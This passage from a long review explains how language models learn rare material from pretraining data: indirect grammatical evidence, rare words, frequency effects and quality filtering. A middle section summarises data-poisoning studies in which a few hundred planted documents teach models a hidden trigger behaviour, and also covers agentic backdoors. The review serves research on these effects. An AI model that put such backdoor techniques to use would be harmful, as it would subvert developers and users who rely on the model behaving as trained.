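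Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. The models could therefore achieve nearly two thirds of the improvement over guessing by learning from other sentences. The search for the phrases may have missed a few, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they deliberately left 300 examples of an altered phrase in the corpus, and the results suggested that a few missed phrases hardly mattered.

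The researchers also replaced the phrases with an order that English does not use, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on those examples passed only 37% of the equivalent tests. They had seen more than two thousand examples of this order, but English has no related constructions. They learned it less well than other models learned the original order, which those models had never seen, from related constructions.

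To find out which related phrases mattered, Misra and Mahowald deleted several types from the training data in turn. Phrases that treat a quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", are about 25 times as common as the construction. Models trained without them gave unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less probability on average. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, even though they look more like the construction. These deletions mattered much less when the model also had direct examples. Models also learned more from 1,224 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from the same number with repetitive ones.

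A result from a single construction might not hold for others. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) therefore removed 15 constructions, one at a time, from a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. One filter deleted every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. They then tested whether a model trained on the remaining text assigned a higher probability to "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" than to "a sketch of lights don't appear". The 15 filters each removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of sentences.

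The models were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their accuracy on the affected tests fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, to 68.8%, where guessing gives 50%. This average makes indirect evidence look somewhat better than it is, because the models failed some tests even with the full corpus. For example, they already scored below 50% on questions such as "Should I ever join?", so their accuracy there had little room to fall.

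One large exception was a rule about the word "only". English allows "Only Bill would ever complain" but not "Even Bill would ever complain". When Patil and colleagues removed sentences in which "ever" or a similar word follows "only", just 0.09% of the corpus, accuracy on such pairs fell from 92% to 63%. The models apparently learned less about this rule from the remaining sentences because it concerns one particular word.

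Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, went on to identify the sentences that help. They trained models on the same Wikipedia corpus and used influence functions to rank each sentence by how much it supported the right choice for each of the 15 constructions. They then retrained without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus. For all 15 constructions, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of 12 points.

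These sentences shared mostly structure with the tests, and little vocabulary. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose "themselves" in a far more complicated sentence about patients. The effects were also specific to each construction. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another construction's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

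The 12-point fall does not mean that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence. Dai and colleagues picked sentences for their estimated effect, whereas Patil and colleagues removed sentences based on their grammar. The largest falls also came mostly in constructions the models had barely learned. And since nobody checked the 60,000 sentences by hand, some may have contained the construction.

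Models seem unable to learn some constructions without direct examples. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to generalize, and describe the generalization reported in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as weak.

### The grammar and the meaning of rare words

A rare word follows the same grammatical rules as thousands of other words but shares little of its meaning with them. In LongTail-Swap, Algayres and colleagues tested models' grasp of grammar and meaning separately. The meaning test swaps two words between sentences, so that a boat sleeps on the mat and a cat sails on the sea. The word-form test swaps forms of the same word, as in "he couldn't sleeping". The agreement test mismatches singular and plural, as in "this renunciations". The table shows, for each test, how many percentage points less accurate models were on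 the rarest words than on words that occurred more than 512 times.

| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |

Rarity hurt the models' grasp of word meaning most and their grasp of grammatical agreement least. A model that splits "renunciations" into a stem and an "s" can recognize that it is plural without knowing the word. In a further experiment, models that processed text one character at a time lost little accuracy on the grammar of rare words but a lot on their meaning.

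Even so, the models did better than chance on the meaning of words that occurred only once. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a model might infer the meaning from parts of the word or learn it from a single update. They also trained models that treated every word as an indivisible unit, which rules out help from parts. On words that occurred once, these models fell to chance when trained on 100 million words of text but stayed above chance when trained on 10 million.

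Algayres and colleagues suspect that the models forgot such words in the larger corpus because they had no more capacity than before, which would fit Huang and colleagues' account of interference. Repetition is another possible reason. Models usually train on corpora this small for many passes, and probably made more passes over the smaller one, so a word that occurred once there may have been repeated more often during training.

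Context can make up for some of the missing examples. When the researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence, accuracy on the meaning of the rarest words rose by about 5 points on average.

### Facts and procedures

Arithmetic problems also share methods even when their numbers differ. Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 that required calculating a two-step sum, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, probably because learning from one worked slope strengthens whatever the model uses to subtract and divide. Learning a single fact, such as when Yale's Beinecke Library opened, helps with almost nothing else.

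The highest-ranked documents fit this explanation. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and all 20 with the 35-billion-parameter model, the top 100 of 5 million documents included some that gave the method as a formula or computer code. The answers appeared in the top 500 for only 7% of the reasoning questions with the smaller model and for none with the larger. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers did find documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps, but these ranked lower.

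Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation mostly did not share influential documents. Similar wording is therefore less likely to explain the result, though some of the overlap did come from how the answers laid out their steps.

With the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if facts depend on a few specific documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear in many documents before a model memorizes it, which would spread the influence out. They also say the result could be noise, since the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to it.

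These experiments show that examples of a procedure can substitute for one another. They don't show that a model can learn a procedure from only a few examples, because subtraction and slopes appear in a huge number of school exercises. If only ten pages explained slopes, each page would probably matter much more.

### Skills that still depend on frequency

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models were more accurate at arithmetic and unit conversion when the numbers and other terms in a question were more common in the training data. In some cases, accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the rarest tenth. Common numbers are often smaller or rounder, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model with a fully general method for multiplication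 should be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of that size.

The contrast with Ruis and colleagues comes partly from their choice of tasks. They chose types of problem on which their models already scored at least 80%, so they were studying procedures the models had largely mastered. A less capable model might rely on various memorized sums instead. The two results would then describe different stages of learning, as in grokking.

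Whole tasks can be rare too. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) studies tasks such as rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Shifting letters by two places takes the same method, but people use that version far less. Ruis and colleagues list the paper among several works in which a model's reasoning depended on how often similar problems occurred in its training data. *Embers of Autoregression* still presents it as remarkable that a system built to predict the next word can do rot-13 at all.

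The pattern extends to models that work with images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counts how often concepts appear in collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures and compares those counts with how well models recognize or draw the concepts. The recognition tests included birds, cars, aircraft and food. Steady gains in performance required exponentially more examples. Developers call performance "zero-shot" when a model gets no examples at the time of the test, but good zero-shot performance may still depend on thousands of examples in pretraining.

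Most of these results come from models that answered immediately or almost immediately. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 can work through an unfamiliar multiplication digit by digit, which turns one rare problem into many common ones. They can also decode a rare shift cipher by writing out the alphabet and counting two places instead of the more common 13. Their accuracy on such tasks should depend much less on whether the particular numbers or cipher appeared in their training data.

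Reasoning reduces the effect of rarity on factual recall but doesn't remove it, as Gemini 3 Pro's results in Calderon and colleagues' test showed. Reasoning should help more with arithmetic, because a model can calculate a sum it has never seen but can't calculate a founding date. How much rarity still affects arithmetic in the strongest models of 2026 is an open question.

### What a skill borrows and what it lacks

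A model seems to need direct data mainly for the parts of a skill that it cannot learn elsewhere. For translation, it can learn nearly everything from ordinary text in each language except the connection between the languages, which a large model can partly infer. Similarly, phrases like "a few days" help a model learn the construction in "a beautiful five days". Other text helps much less with the meaning of a rare word, and it may not help at all with the answer to a factual question.

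Many tasks require both a general method and specific facts. To say which of two countries is larger, a model needs a general way to compare sizes and some knowledge of each country's size. This may be one reason Chan and colleagues' small models could fail to learn the comparison from several thousand correct examples.

It is hard to predict what a model can learn from indirect evidence. Patil and colleagues removed the sentences relevant to the rule that makes "no actor arrived at at most six lakes" ungrammatical, and could not say what else would teach a model that rule. Yet transformers trained without those sentences scored 6 points lower on one test of the rule and 4 points higher on another. A model may also be able to piece together a missing fact from scattered hints.

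The results for "only" also complicate the distinction, because the need for direct examples depends on the type of model as well as on the corpus. Transformers lost 29 points without direct examples of "only", but Patil and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network, on the same filtered text, and these lost just 7. The remaining sentences must have contained useful evidence that the transformers did not use. Dai and colleagues' results support this, because removing just the indirect evidence for "only" lowered transformers' accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

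## Does the number of examples matter, or their share of the corpus?

When a model can learn something only from direct examples, it may need a fixed number of them or a fixed share of the corpus. Experiments with planted trigger phrases suggest that the number matters, while experiments with invented biographies suggest that the share does. Both results can be right if a model needs enough examples to learn something and needs to see them often enough to retain it.

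### 250 documents at every model size

The main evidence that the number of examples matters comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a training corpus to change the finished model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model generate nonsense after a trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a clear breakdown.

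With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but no model reliably learned the behaviour with 100. The table covers the runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study found makes the best use of computation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Training tokens per planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
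| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

Model size and corpus size grow together in this table, so larger models might have needed a smaller share only because they learn more from each example. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. Across this fourfold range, the behaviour appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents.

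Comparing the runs with 250 and 500 documents provides another check, because the share doubles while the model and the rest of the corpus stay the same. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after about 100 to 125 documents in both cases. The runs with 100 documents therefore seem to have ended just before the models would have begun to respond.

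### Density, order and fading

Souly and colleagues then resumed training a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how the examples were distributed in the data. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The trigger worked about as well after the same number of examples, whether they made up 0.1% of the training data, 5%, or a share in between. Each example had somewhat less effect when a batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates as well as a certain number of examples.

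The amount of ordinary text the model had already processed made little difference. Whether it had trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches beforehand, it learned the switch after about four batches made up entirely of such examples. Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number needed depends on the behaviour and on how the examples reach the model.

The number of examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which scales the size of each update to the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further), 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But when they varied the learning rate on the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

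The amount of other data mattered again when the trigger examples all came at the start or end of training. In Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, if the trigger examples came first, later clean fine-tuning eventually removed their effect. If they came last, the model needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The number needed is therefore closer to constant when the examples are scattered through training.

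Even after the language switch had become almost perfectly reliable in Pythia, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text slowly weakened it. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, like the forgetting of facts that Chang and colleagues measured. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour weakened it much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

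### The same count in a larger corpus

By contrast, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) suggests that share matters for how well models memorize book passages, personal details and test questions. The researchers inserted each text between 0 and 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts less well from the larger corpus. The number of copies and the model size were the same, so the fivefold drop in share is the likely cause.

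Longer gaps between copies could explain this. In the larger corpus, five times as much other text separates one copy from the next, which gives the model more time to forget. Wei and colleagues found direct evidence of this forgetting in 1-billion-parameter models. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model that received them throughout training.

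In Wei and colleagues' experiment, dilution only weakened memorization. When Gu and colleagues mixed biographies with web text, a low share of biographies prevented learning almost entirely. Their 70-million-parameter model recalled nearly nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had a similar cutoff, with accuracy near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% when they made up 40%.

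### Why more exposures may not help

Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, in which a model uses its capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, also explains why longer training doesn't help. Suppose that biographies make up a fraction $r$ of the corpus and that a particular fact comes up with probability $p$ within them. Storing one more bit of that fact lowers the model's average loss by $rp$. The same bit could instead improve predictions on web text, where loss falls as $A M^{-\alpha}$ with the capacity $M$. The fact is worth storing only if

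$$r\,p \;>\; (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The left side is the fact's frequency in the whole corpus, and the right side is the value of the last bit used for web text. Training length appears on neither side because a longer run adds exposures to the fact without changing its frequency.

Real training does not always reach this ideal allocation, and the experiments cannot rule out extremely slow learning below the threshold. When biographies made up more than 40% of the text, halving their share roughly doubled the number of steps that 70-million-parameter models needed. Below that, the number of steps rose much faster as the share fell. At 25%, the models needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

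The frequency of each fact matters more than the number of tokens about its subject. Gu and colleagues showed this with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, which they kept at 10% of the training text. They added compressed entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, with 30% as many tokens as the original biographies. This roughly tripled the frequency of those facts, and the model learned about 20 times as many of them. A small increase in frequency can have a large effect when many facts appear just slightly less often than the model needs to learn them.

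Skills can have a threshold too. Gu and colleagues trained small models on web text mixed with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, each with new numbers. The models again went abruptly from failing to succeeding as the share of examples increased.

### How both results can hold

The trigger documents may never have been rare enough to fall below a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each person appeared about once every 107 million tokens. If that interval grows as model size to the power of 1.15, the exponent they measured, a 600-million-parameter model could learn a fact that appeared once every 1.3 billion tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model could learn one that appeared once every 43 billion.

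Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came up far more often, once every 48 million tokens for the smaller of these models and once every 1.04 billion for the larger, or about 26 and 42 times as often as the estimated threshold requires. The margin hardly changes with size because, at 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between a fixed number of documents grows in proportion to the model, while the longest gap that meets the threshold grows slightly faster. So a share threshold could exist without affecting any run in which model and corpus grow together.

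On this reading, the runs with 100 documents failed because they had too few examples, while Gu and colleagues' model failed because its examples made up too small a share of the corpus, despite thousands of exposures. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from small models and treats a trigger phrase like a biography. Researchers could test it by training a 600-million-parameter model on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that includes 250 trigger documents. The model would see one every 60 billion tokens on average, so it should fail to learn the trigger. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used for that model size had only 24 billion tokens.

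Wei and colleagues' texts were much closer to the estimated threshold, which is about one exposure every 25 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sixteen copies is one every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one every 31 billion in the larger. This may be why a fivefold dilution had a visible effect, although the low number of exposures could also have contributed.

The material also differed. Ordinary text rarely pushes the model towards a different response to a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, whereas a biography shares its names, cities and sentence patterns with many other texts. The trigger documents all taught one simple association, which takes up very little capacity, while 320,000 biographies, each with five attributes, contain 1.6 million separate facts. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

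Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) use a mathematical model to show how the lack of competing data could matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* studies how corrupted examples worsen predictions on ordinary data, rather than how a model learns a triggered behaviour. In the mathematical model, each example provides evidence about one of many separate features, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is corrupted, and a cap $\tau$ limits the influence of extreme examples.

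If each feature has only a few clean examples, one corrupted example can shift the model's estimate by an amount proportional to the cap $\tau$. The squared error on that feature is then proportional to $\tau^2$, and the number of affected features grows with the corrupted share $\varepsilon$, so the total damage is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the corrupted ones, so the shift is only $\varepsilon\tau$ and the damage is proportional to $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$. If $\tau$ is fixed, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

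A tighter cap also discards useful information from rare but valid examples. Halder and colleagues calculate the cap that best balances these costs, which gives

$$\text{damage} \propto \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)} \;\;\text{(few clean examples)}, \qquad \text{damage} \propto \varepsilon^{2-2/q} \;\;\text{(many clean examples)}$$

where a smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common. For $q = 2$, the damage grows as the square root of the corrupted share in the first case and in direct proportion to it in the second. A trigger phrase is like a feature with no clean examples at all, because additional text about other things does nothing to correct it. That comparison is only an analogy, and Halder and colleagues present their own link to language models as a hypothesis.

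### When dilution strengthens an effect

Clean data can even help a model learn from the examples it dilutes. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the same model had produced without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, but never for other users.

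Longer training does not explain the difference, since training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. The effect also occurs when the habit is not passed on through numbers. In another experiment, 600 examples paired the name Michael with obsolete bird names. Trained on these alone, Qwen3 answered Michael as if it were the 19th century 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that rate to 72%.

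Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples tell the model what to associate with the habit. In the original 5,000 lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either. It attributes it mostly to the task, which is a much more prominent feature of the prompt than one name. Lists for other users separate the two. In a simple regression model, the fraction of the habit that carries over to ordinary prompts with the name is

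$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of examples with the name, $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, and $q$ (unrelated to Halder and colleagues' $q$) measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task or to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 lists alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched ones added.

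The formula also predicts that unrelated data will not help, because $q$ is then zero. Indeed, when general instructions replaced the clean lists, training produced no German answers. With abundant similar data, the last term in the denominator vanishes, and $L$ depends only on the count $n_p$. Pretraining corpora may already be in this range, since they contain huge amounts of text without the trigger. That would fit Souly and colleagues' result, but Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, almost entirely on two small language models.

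With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists had the name, and was zero when all or none of them did. The number of lists with the name also mattered, because the same share could have an effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 lists with the name had some effect and 400 had none.

Adding enough clean data weakened the effect. With 500 named lists, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began when the average batch contained fewer than one named list. The formula leaves out batches, so it does not predict this. It is uncertain how much clean data it takes to weaken the effect, because results with 500 named lists varied widely between runs, and with 1,500 there was no clear decline even after 400,000 clean lists were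 added.

### What a few hundred documents can teach

Souly and colleagues' experiments show that a few hundred documents can teach a model to respond to a cue with a particular behaviour, but not that so few can teach it a new ability. Generating nonsense takes no skill, and the Pythia model that switched to German had presumably learned the language from the rest of its corpus. Anthropic describes the behaviours as simple and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex triggered behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, mostly with planted text at 0.1% of the corpus, and found that larger models learned it more often.

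A real capability usually depends on many facts and steps, so the available exposures are divided among them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per statement, that is enough to state one fact 21,000 times, or 1,000 facts 21 times each. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, small models needed roughly 10 to 100 exposures to recall a fact, so 21 exposures could be too few for many of the 1,000 facts. The model would also have to learn how to use the facts together.

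Wei and colleagues showed that a model can memorize test questions without learning the task. Training on a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on three of the tests. But on questions the researchers had not inserted, the models mostly did no better than models trained without any test questions. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, they did worse. Some models even did worse on questions they had trained on when the format was different.

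A few hundred documents could still matter a great deal to a model that has already learned most of what a capability requires, as large models have for translation. The effect of documents that a filter misses therefore depends on both their number and what the model can learn from the rest of the corpus.

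## What happens to rare material when a corpus is filtered for quality?

Most of the text that crawlers collect from the web never reaches a language model. Developers curate it by selecting, removing, deduplicating and reweighting documents before or during training. Filtering is the part of curation that removes documents because of their quality or topic. For a given amount of training, filtering usually raises average benchmark scores. It can also remove most of the few pages that mention a rare fact, and developers seldom measure that loss.

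### From web page to training text

The usual source of text is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing twelve years of this archive to an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens.

| After this step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 184.9 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| Removing spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion |
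| Rule-based filters | 34.2 billion |
| Filtering by a quality model | 23.2 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 8.0 billion |
| Removing pages with nearly the same meaning | 6.4 billion |

They then sampled the final corpus from the remaining 6.4 billion documents.

Rare material can disappear before any filter judges its quality. A program called an extractor first separates a page's main text from its underlying code, menus and advertisements. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) reports that when the same filters were applied after each of three common extractors, 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one extractor. Average benchmark scores were similar, so most developers had treated the extractors as interchangeable, but one of them lowered scores on tables and computer code by up to 3.6 points.

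Next, a small classifier identifies each page's language. FineWeb, a widely used 15-trillion-token corpus, keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Pages that mix languages may fail this test, although such pages helped PaLM learn to translate. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) uses the same threshold but moves pages that score below it to a multilingual collection instead of deleting them.

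Rule-based filters then remove pages that look like junk. One popular set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, rejects pages with fewer than 50 words, too many symbols or too few alphabetic words. These rules also reject pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues loosened or dropped eight of them and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. With the original thresholds, only 12.7 billion documents would have passed, instead of 34.2 billion. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) describes a similar problem with a rule that rejects a page if most of its lines lack closing punctuation, because menus and footers can make a good page fail.

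After these steps, developers apply a quality classifier and remove duplicates, and some also have a model rewrite weak pages. Many save their preferred sources for mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mixture of the best web text with mathematics, code, and question-and-answer data. Models may be less likely to learn facts missing from this late mixture, since Gottesman and colleagues' models learned the highest percentage of facts near the end of training.

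### What quality classifiers favour

A quality classifier learns to tell a small reference set of "good" documents from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how likely the document is in each set. Suppose that village histories make up 0.3% of the web and 0.1% of the reference set. A typical one would score about 0.25. If they were equally common in both, it would score 0.5, however rare they were. A topic therefore suffers from being scarcer in the reference set than on the web, and a well-written page on a topic the reference set lacks may score close to zero.

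Developers choose very different reference sets. DCLM, another popular corpus, uses sample instructions with responses and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from FineWeb, uses a language model's ratings of educational value. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that even the particular sample of reference documents strongly affects which fields of knowledge remain after filtering. The threshold also affects how much text remains. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a minimum rating of 3 and would keep 5.4 trillion at 2.

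Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on data filtered with increasing strictness. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But with most reference sets, which are collections of documents selected as good text, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference documents. In the set the researchers examined most closely, the loss rose sharply on the tenth of documents that looked most like ordinary web pages. They argue that these documents are probably of lower quality, which fits the benchmark results, although the documents had been selected as good text.

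Filters remove some groups' writing more than others', a pattern researchers first documented in older corpora. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that C4's list of banned words disproportionately removed text in African American English. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) recreated GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to school newspapers. The filter favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that quality filters improved benchmark results but made models more likely to generate toxic text. Toxicity filters reduced that risk but also lowered general performance.

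Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, their term for the same variety of English, in 12 corpora. C4's blocklist removed 37% of the documents that a classifier labelled as this variety, but only about 8% of the whole corpus. Documents with this label made up 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. The researchers tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove this variety than mainstream white American English.

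The counts are unreliable, because native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the labelled C4 documents they read. Comparisons between the filtered and unfiltered versions are more trustworthy, provided the classifier makes similar errors in both. The blocklist also removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, so a larger count isn't always better.

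Filters can also narrow factual knowledge. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of filters on web pages that ranked just below the top tier at Amazon. Stricter filters generally improved performance in mathematics but hurt it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, where the two worst filters raised the loss by more than 5%. Keeping only text with no ties to a particular culture also improved performance in mathematics and code but slightly worsened it on MMLU, which includes law and regional history.

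### Why average scores can rise while the tail shrinks

Removing the same fraction of mentions harms rare facts much more than common ones. The table uses an S-shaped curve through two points from Lu and Zhang's experiments, 20% recall at 10 exposures and 80% at 100. It assumes that a filter removes four fifths of the mentions of every fact and that cleaner text raises reasoning scores by 5 points.

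| Type of question | Share of test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Facts with 10,000 mentions, cut to 2,000 | 45% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Facts with 20 mentions, cut to 4 | 5% | 37% | 8% |
| Whole test | 100% | 71.8% | 72.6% |

The average improves even though the model loses more than three quarters of the rare facts it could recall. A filter can have this effect without targeting rare topics.

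Real models show similar offsetting changes. The table compares 7-billion-parameter base models from two generations of the Olmo family, using scores from *Olmo 3*.

| Test | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.7 | 54.7 |
| Code | 10.4 | 30.7 |
| Jeopardy trivia | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Natural Questions, a set of factual questions | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Average of nine question-answering and language tests, including the two above | 72.4 | 72.5 |

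The nine-test average does not show the ten-point fall in the trivia score. The developers changed much more than the filters between the two generations, so the fall may have other causes. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, though it used fine-tuning data. A stricter filter raised the average of six benchmarks from 67.98 to 68.83 with 37.5% fewer examples, but the score on one benchmark fell by 2.2 points.

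Some losses from filtering would not show up in benchmark scores. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorts 30.9 billion web documents by language and region and compares them with 277 benchmarks of cultural knowledge. It counts 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi. None of the benchmarks covers Chichewa in any of the paper's 14 categories, so a developer could delete all 546 documents without lowering any of these scores.

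### What the rejected pages contain

A fact on a rejected page may also appear on pages that pass the filter. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions from pages that DCLM's classifier would reject. Each question has two documented, conflicting answers. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August.

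On questions with two documented answers, the three strongest of 32 models gave at least one of them, and no wrong ones, more than 97% of the time, but gave both only about half the time. Smaller models did much worse. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 failed on 24% of the questions, and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 81%. Models were more likely to give both answers when the less common one had more supporting documents, so filtering may harm minority accounts of a subject more than the main one. However, the link between document counts and answers is only a correlation, and the researchers counted documents in a public corpus rather than in each model's training data.

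The test probably understates what filtering removes. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in authoritative sources elsewhere on the web. This rule excludes facts that appear only on rejected pages, and those are the facts a filter could remove completely.

How hard a page is to predict is also a poor test of its value. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that European Portuguese pages rejected by two standard sets of rules were harder for four language models to predict than pages that passed, and treats this as confirmation that the rejected pages were poor. But a good page would also be hard to predict if it were full of unfamiliar village names.

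With enough computation, even poor pages can improve a model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The DCLM pipeline kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, after many passes over it. These larger models also benefited from extra pages of shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

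This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models retain rare material that smaller ones lose. However, Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on three general corpora, which is a poor measure of whether a model has learned rare facts. Each filtered version also contained far less text, so models trained on it saw the same text many more times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection without filtering could become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about a million times the computation used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For now, developers with limited budgets have good reason to filter.

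### Deduplication

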